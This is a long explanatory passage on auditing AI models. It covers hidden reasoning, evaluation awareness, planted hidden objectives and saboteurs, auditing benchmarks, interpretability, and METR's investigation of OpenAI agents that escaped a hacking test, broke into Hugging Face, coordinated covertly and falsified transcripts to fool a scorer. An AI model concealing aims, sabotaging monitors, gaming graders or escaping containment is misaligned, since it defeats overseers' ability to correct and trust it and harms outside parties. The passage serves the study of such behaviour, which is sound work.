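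Architecture could weaken the argument further. Some designs pass the signal through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model take more steps before it has to write. Axios mentions a report in The Information that Astra used a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Redwood Research (2026), a non-profit that studies AI safety, wants developers to publish regular, externally verified information on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has developers file reports on monitorability, but these go to the EU's AI Office.

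### Who the model thinks is asking

An auditor can also affect a model's answers by being recognisable. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how a model behaves when its user's identity is given or can be inferred. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, conveyed mostly through an email address and a short memory file. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented colleagues of those people, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

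Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users that it would act as it had just said. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are small, but the effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 percentage points. The researchers repeated the comparison for her on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to her than to an ordinary user, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin.

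The reasoning text rarely revealed this. It explicitly referred to recognising the user in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 per cent), although the researchers had only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning. In the wider comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30 per cent of its accounts, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent.

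We can't turn these figures into a faithfulness rate like the 25 per cent above, because the identity shifted the average answer and nobody knows which individual answers it changed. The invented colleagues, who shared the famous researchers' employer but not their names, caused a weaker version of the same shift. An email address at a well-known testing organisation might therefore affect the results, so auditors should run at least some tests from ordinary customers' accounts.

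Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, so an empty user account isn't a neutral substitute for a real user's. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 American users put the same questions to ChatGPT just before the midterm elections, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions in each setting showed how much the answers varied when the setting stayed the same. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The results are preliminary and the shift is slight, but an auditor working from a new account would have missed it.

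### Checking an account against other evidence

An audited party can supply explanations that mislead, so auditors need evidence that doesn't come from the explanation itself.

The simplest check is to change the input, as a lender can by raising the income listed on an application. Suppose the insurer's assistant writes that it flagged the storm claim because the repair invoice predates the storm. The auditor prepares four versions of the claim, keeps every document consistent, and runs each version 100 times.

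| Version of the claim | Times flagged |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| Invoice date corrected | 45 |
| Address moved to another neighbourhood | 50 |
| Both changed | 10 |

The assistant's account was true but incomplete, because the invoice date mattered but moving the address mattered almost as much. An auditor who tested only the stated reason would have seen the flags fall by 40 and might have stopped there. To choose which unstated causes to test, auditors can draw on complaints, discrimination law and past failures in similar systems. They can also use most of OpenAI's test data, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a way to filter out cases in which the result is mostly noise.

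The wording of a test can also change the result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with and without a line saying that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57 against 53 per cent). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it is still a good reason to make test claims look like real ones.

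A second check compares the account with what the model did. The same author first thought the graders had wrongly accused Fable of cheating, because its descriptions of its solutions seemed honest, but the code used different numbers from the ones described. In a related check, UK AISI compared models' reasoning with their final outputs and found misleading outputs significantly more often from Claude Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor could check whether the insurer's assistant had opened the invoice before it cited the date.

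Both comparisons depend on the records the auditor gets. A summary of the reasoning may omit the one sentence that matters, so the auditor should ask for the full text, and also whether the developer ever graded that text during training. OpenAI discovered that it had done so by accident. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that the reasoning would probably still reveal attempts at damaging actions, but that the grading might have suppressed other evidence of misaligned goals. The insurer can't meet either request, since only the developer has this information.

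The third check, for auditors with white-box access, uses the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe the audited model's internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the activity from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activity matches the original poorly, so training favours more informative descriptions. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

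The descriptions are also generated text, and training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods, as an auditor would have to.

Even a well-supported finding of this kind can be hard to use. Anthropic reported that internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reader therefore can't tell whether Mythos behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

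## Anthropic's blind auditing exercise and the value of looking inside a model

An auditor of a commercial model rarely learns what the audit missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Anthropic avoided this problem by building a model with a known fault and asking researchers to find it without telling them what it was. The company published the exercise in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It is probably the best-known evidence that auditors need to see more than a model's answers, though later experiments support that conclusion for only some kinds of audit.

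### A model with a concealed aim

Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, to grade its answers. The grades are imperfect, so the language model can learn to give answers that get high grades instead of answers that serve the user. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how Anthropic's researchers created an extreme case of this. They taught a version of Claude that reward models had 52 particular biases, all fictional, and trained it to put high grades ahead of what users wanted. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. The researchers then trained the model to hide that it was pursuing high grades when asked about it.

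Four teams investigated the model over a few days without knowing its aim. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send it questions, as a customer would. To succeed, a team had to find the aim behind the model's odd behaviour. Reporting chocolate in a stew recipe as a harmless oddity wouldn't have been enough. Only the three teams with more access found the aim.

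Four teams are too few to prove much. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs.

One technique took advantage of a gap in the model's training. A chat model can write either side of a conversation, but the researchers had trained this one to hide its objective only when it wrote the assistant's side. When they made it write the user's next message instead, it sometimes revealed the objective. The technique doesn't require access to the model's weights, but many developers don't let customers use it.

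### Splitting a model's activity into features

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often recognise. As a language model reads an insurance claim, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers for every word. A single number usually doesn't correspond to an idea such as "invoice", because the model spreads each idea over many numbers and uses each number for many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list, *x*, as a sum of patterns from a large fixed collection:

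x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature at that word. The training favours an accurate copy of the list but penalises using many features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one word. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is strongest and see what they have in common.

For the storm claim, an auditor might find "late invoice" at 6.2, "roof damage" at 3.9, "poor neighbourhood" at 2.5 and almost nothing else. This would be a good reason to investigate whether the neighbourhood affected the flag, but the auditor would still have to set that feature to zero and see whether the flag disappeared. The label might also be wrong, and the autoencoder's copy of the list always leaves something out.

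In Anthropic's exercise, some features became active when the model was processing its hidden aim, even if the question was innocent. Features give some indication of what the model is using for a particular answer, whereas a search of the training data shows only what it could have learned.

Two later experiments give a better indication of how much looking inside a model adds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described giving the same exercise to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to stick to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. Anthropic had used the exercise to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar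 model.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents that could use their tool for describing a model's internal activity in words. These agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than other agents did, and they could succeed without access to its training data. Developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, so a tool that can partly replace that search would be valuable to auditors.

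### What a clean result is worth

Samuel Marks, who led the original research, told VentureBeat that a developer could one day give a new model to people with a proven record of finding hidden aims. If they found nothing, that would provide some assurance.

How much a reader can learn from a clean audit report depends on how often the auditors find a hidden aim when a model has one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and the auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find 75 per cent of hidden aims, a clean report lowers the chance that a model has one from 10 to 2.7 per cent. If they find 42 per cent, the chance is still 6.1 per cent. At 13 per cent it is 8.8 per cent, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from a clean report by one of Anthropic's single agents.

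Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audits with planted faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them changed the code so that the monitor no longer looked for deception. An automated auditor tested the three saboteurs and two harmless models in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and correctly identified all five models.

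The automated auditor's reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but its overall report left out the evidence on the other two, and their average scores barely differed from those of the harmless models. For example, if 2,090 conversations score 2 for bad behaviour and ten score 10, the average is 2.04. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

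The sabotaging models hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, so the test was fairly easy. It also wasn't independent assurance, since an Anthropic employee audited the company's models. But Anthropic published how its audit performed when there was a problem to find, which companies seldom do.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests or praise work by Anthropic's researchers but not by other people.

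Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. All then had further training not to confess, and half of each group had a stronger form that also penalised confessions. Before this training, the models taught with documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests, and those taught with conversations in about 9 per cent. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the stronger training cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent.

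An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every run it could name up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue outside the chat format, from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes as the user, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
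| Opening words that the model must use in its answer, from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations recorded by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't need the model's weights. They depended heavily on the helper model, which wrote and ran a variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was about 35 per cent, no better than with ordinary chat.

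The five white-box tools did best on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

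Developers don't normally train a model on documents that describe its faults, so the harder models may be a better guide to real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind future frontier models will resemble. All 56 models may also be easier to audit than a model whose faults came from ordinary training, because narrow extra training tends to leave clear traces in a model's internal activity.

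### Why a good tool may not help

Many of the tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent still didn't find the behaviour. Sometimes it didn't use the tool. For example, one tool let the agent make the model continue plain text, but in two-thirds of the runs where this tool was available, the agent never used it.

In other runs, the tool distracted the agent. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. An agent with recordings from the other automated auditor asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own.

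The agent could also have the right evidence and misunderstand it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

Features did sometimes help a lot. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With features, it succeeded in 8, because they pointed it towards AI policy. But it did even better, succeeding in 15, when a helper model supplied the opening words of answers.

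The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools. But the scoring was generous. An agent that named the right behaviour and nine wrong ones got full credit, while a real audit report with nine false accusations would be close to useless. Before relying on a tool, auditors should test whether it helps people or agents reach more correct conclusions, and how many false ones they reach with it. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so outsiders can run such tests.

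### Three audits with different resources

The helper models in *AuditBench* made up for a lack of access by running far more prompts. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trade-offs directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated three audits, each using a small neural network, called a detector, as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the detector could see (access), how many queries it could use (data), and how large it was (compute).

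| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector had to find | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input | Whether a language model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba |
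| Queries the detector could use | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Size of detector, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access |

In the fairness audit, a larger detector reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the detector was reasonably large. Seeing more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. In the hiring example from New York, the software selected 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. The standard error of that 16-point gap is about 6.5 points with 100 applicants of each sex and about 2 points with 1,000 of each, whether or not the auditor sees inside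 the software.

The second audit looked for a kind of cheating. For example, an auditor might send a rejected woman's application to a hiring tool, and the vendor might secretly run a similar man's application instead and report that result. The auditor would see "accept", a plausible answer.

Goyal and colleagues score detectors by the chance that they rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With only the model's final answer, the detector stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains the most information about what the model actually received. The vendor in this experiment passed on the real internal activity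 for the swapped input, and a vendor who also faked that activity would be harder to catch.

### The exchange rate

If two combinations of resources lead to equally good audits, an auditor can substitute one resource for another. Goyal and colleagues use the term "exchange rate" for how much of one resource replaces a given amount of another. Their lie detection results are the clearest example. The scores below are averages, and the score for 100 conversations without internal activity is approximate.

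| | 100 labelled conversations | 3,000 labelled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal activity | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activity from the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 conversations and activity from one layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no activity, so adding one layer helped more than having 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

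How well extra data can substitute for access to a model's internal activity varies from model to model. Detectors that used only the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's model was the only one where enough extra data could make up for not seeing internal activity. For swapped answers, extra queries did not help an auditor who saw only the final answers.

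The high scores for lie detection also depended on the kind of lie. The researchers trained their detectors on replies from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure, the scores on two models were below 0.50. More training data tended to make these results slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie. An auditor of the insurer's assistant would mostly worry about lies that nobody had asked for, which these detectors might well miss.

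The two audits of small classifiers also tested systems much simpler than commercial AI, with only five inputs each. "Compute" in these audits meant only the size of the detector, so an auditor who uses a lot of compute to run helper models, as in *AuditBench*, could gain much more from it than these results suggest.

### How much access to ask for

In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argued that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, study its internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. It also argued that auditors need documents, code and information about training. The results on swapped answers and the fourth team's failure in Anthropic's exercise support this. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. But white-box access hardly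 improved the fairness audit, and *AuditBench*'s most successful tools didn't use it.

Developers object that access could expose trade secrets and people's private information. Even black-box access carries risks, because outsiders have used ordinary queries to infer details of a model's design, extract training data, copy the model's abilities and bypass its safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* proposed technical, physical and legal protections, such as having auditors work through a controlled interface without copying the weights.

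Auditors can also make smaller requests. They could ask to write the user's side of a conversation, have the model continue plain text, and send many more queries than a normal customer. This access would cover most of the methods that worked in *AuditBench*. If they need to see the model's internal activity, they could ask for one layer's response to their own queries while the developer keeps the weights.

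Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could negotiate such packages, and that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. An auditor checking whether the insurer's assistant flags one neighbourhood more than another, for example, should mainly ask for a large number of queries. If the question is whether a vendor has swapped the answers, the auditor should insist on access to the model's internal activity.

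Developers may offer auditors many queries, which are easy to provide, in place of access that nothing can replace. The auditor may not be able to tell that the queries are inadequate, because measuring how many queries make up for a given kind of missing access requires full access to the model. Independent researchers would have to measure this on open models, and auditors would have to hope that closed models are similar.

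### What interpretability can provide now

An auditor might still want a complete account of how a model reaches its decisions. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards one by breaking models into understandable parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring its models. Lindsey adds that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

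One reason for the change was that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems, and wanted to know why the models acted as they did. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

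Some researchers still hope for a fuller understanding of models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In one well-known image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, they could make sense of at least 99 per cent. Cammarata says that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents the larger argument as a working hypothesis. Goodfire would benefit if the argument were right. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how billions of connections combined to flag one storm claim.

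Developers can't yet fully explain how their frontier models work. If the audit criteria require a full explanation, every such model will fail, or the auditor will end up accepting a plausible story. Developers can answer narrower questions, such as whether the neighbourhood affects which claims the assistant flags. To test this, the auditor could have the developer suppress the model's internal activity related to neighbourhood and rerun several hundred claims. The auditor should then check the result by changing the addresses on those claims, a test that doesn't depend on the developer's tools.

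Auditors also need to know how often their tools miss things. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood. To test the tools, the developer could repeat Anthropic's exercise on a smaller scale by training several copies of its model to favour one neighbourhood, mixing them with normal copies, and giving them all to the auditor without saying which is which. Finding no bias in the real assistant would mean very little if the tools had caught only two of ten altered copies, but it would be much better evidence if they had caught all ten, at least about biases that resemble the planted one.

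## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach

Anthropic could check its auditors' answers because it had planted the faults itself, but after a real incident nobody knows the answer in advance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Most of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

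OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate why the agents had done it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a 91-page report published on 26 August, is probably the most detailed outside attempt so far to explain why a developer's model acted as it did. The investigators asked what auditors usually ask, which is why the system did one particular thing and how anyone knows. But the report isn't assurance in the accounting sense, because they had no criteria to judge OpenAI against and gave no opinion on the company.

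### The terms

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research and joined under a contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble a list METR had drawn up for such investigations, but they omit three of its items: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

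METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits, and it used about $400,000 worth, all on OpenAI's models. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data, and they talked in some depth with nine of its researchers. They saw the agents' raw reasoning but not the weights, so they had a form of grey-box access.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so readers must rely on the investigators' paraphrases for the rest.

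### Checking that the records were complete

The final evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, even though they were supposed to work separately.

An auditor who gets records from the audited company has to find out what is missing. OpenAI's early selection contained about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

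OpenAI then ran a simpler search, for agents that had interacted with the main message board during the incident, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author, leaving one unexplained. From that result, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that agents whose transcripts were not supplied wrote fewer than 5 per cent of the messages. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR estimates that it could see a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

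| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts in two batches, with the full message record arriving late on the last day | They knew too little about the records to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with better ways to match messages to agents | They understood the agents' ethical reasoning better, but most of the activity was missing and they were unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
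| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | They could follow large joint projects, and they discovered that agents had falsified parts of the record |

After the first visit, METR proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records because collecting more would take too long, and METR agreed on condition that it could describe the gaps. In the second draft, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller set. OpenAI seems to have been persuaded more by a measured gap in a report it knew would become public than by the original request.

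### Records that the agents had falsified

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to mislead the automated scorer that they expected to check their work.

The investigators' first search for deception missed this, and their later dedicated search overlooked several cases that they knew about from other evidence. A more ambitious falsification might leave no trace. METR argues that if agents had managed one, the transcripts would probably also show moderately ambitious attempts, and it found none. This inference is sensible, but it depends on searches that had missed simpler cases.

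The message record has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained more control over the system that stored it. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have altered the messages, because the agents had little reason to, but couldn't rule it out.

Ninety-six doctored transcripts make little difference to a count of how many agents took part in the attack, but they matter much more for judging whether agents hid things from people, because the best evidence of that would be the hardest to find.

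The two reports also appear to disagree. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the one METR received, but neither report says so, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. An auditor would want to know which log is authoritative and whether an agent under test can access it.

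Auditors also benefit from records from a source other than the developer. Hugging Face had published its own timeline in July, and METR used both that and OpenAI's timeline for technical details of the intrusion.

### AI analysts that made mistakes

The investigators had six days and could not have read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the whole set would come to nearly two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

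These analysts were often wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review that account, it suggested that the third might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

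The AI analysts mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators never saw it lie to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Accountants' independence rules were not written for AI analysts, but a human auditor closely related to a suspect would clearly be unacceptable.

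Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though not the ordinary mistakes. The investigators could also have hidden invented incidents among the transcripts to measure how many the analysts missed, much as Anthropic did with its planted saboteurs.

### From the records to a motive

METR concluded that the agents' main motive, meaning the aim that best explains what they did and wrote, was to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many people assumed instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test.

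The timing is the strongest evidence. Agents started the main message board on 8 July and worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. The attack began on 11 July, so most of the agents involved had no need to steal answers. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds. A few elsewhere may be hours out, but that wouldn't change the order of two events more than two days apart.

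The agents' reasoning explains why they carried on. They had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had reached the answer by the intended method. OpenAI didn't run that check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The investigators needed the reasoning text to discover this false belief, which would have been hard to infer from the agents' actions alone. Newer models write down less of their reasoning.

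The agents' actions are consistent with what they wrote. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to send other agents information about the scorer, which would make little sense if they were only looking for answers.

The investigators also had an AI analyst label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail, which weakens this evidence. If the analyst had mislabelled a third of the agents that mainly wanted solutions or records as mainly interested in the scorer, the two groups would really have been equal, at about 45 each. METR thought the two motives were often hard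 to separate, since an agent could look through others' records for clues about the scorer.

An experiment would have been more convincing. The investigators could have told new agents that nobody would check their method, and watched whether they still looked for the scorer. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had shut down, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers.

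METR doesn't hold all its conclusions equally firmly.

| Conclusion | How firmly METR holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Firmly | An AI model decided which agents had joined |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Fairly firmly | Unchecked labels and no experiments |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Firmly | The search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
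| No agent alerted a person | Fairly firmly | The search depended on AI analysts |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Tentatively | A few serious cases could have escaped the search |
| Agents didn't manage to change older entries in their transcripts | Fairly firmly, up to 13 July | A successful change might be invisible |

The third conclusion concerns whether the agents objected to the attack or reported it. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. Across all the transcripts, the analysts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none did.

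### Why the agents were like this

The agents' aim of fooling a scorer doesn't explain why OpenAI had models that would attack another company to do it. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the damage went, and whether the planned fixes would work.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in it are impossible to break into by the intended method, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Figures from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. Impossibility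 may not explain the whole difference, because agents stuck on a task also worked for longer and had more time to find the board.

OpenAI has given the only account of the training. In its technical report, it says it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents that got results by unintended means, which would have made them more likely to try again. OpenAI believes the communication began because it had trained models to collaborate on shared tasks, and they also collaborated on tasks they were meant to do alone.

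This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had far more data than the outside investigators. But OpenAI is explaining its own failure, and nobody outside the company has checked the explanation against the training data. Its account of the agents' motive also shows why a check would be useful. Both of its publications describe agents looking for solutions online, and the shorter one calls this a primary driver of the incident. But the shorter one later says that most agents already had the right answer and often continued because of what they believed about the scorer, which is close to METR's view. The difference matters because a developer that thinks its agents were looking for answers might hide the answers better, which would do little about agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

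The investigators had also agreed to a scope that excluded the decisions of OpenAI's staff. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same hacking test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Why nobody stopped the tests is a more ordinary audit question than why a model attacked Hugging Face, and documents and interviews would answer much of it.

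### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The outside investigators arrived on 29 July, so neither decision resulted from their work.

In August OpenAI announced longer-term changes. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and is developing training to make them distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run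 was still on hold.

The training changes match what METR found about impossible tasks and agents taking orders from one another. But no particular change can be traced to the investigators, because OpenAI had the same transcripts and says only that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". The investigators' clearest effect on the company was getting it to collect a nearly complete set of transcripts.

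No one independent has tested the changes either. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor ought to catch an incident that its builders studied while improving it, so a fairer test would use misbehaviour they hadn't seen.

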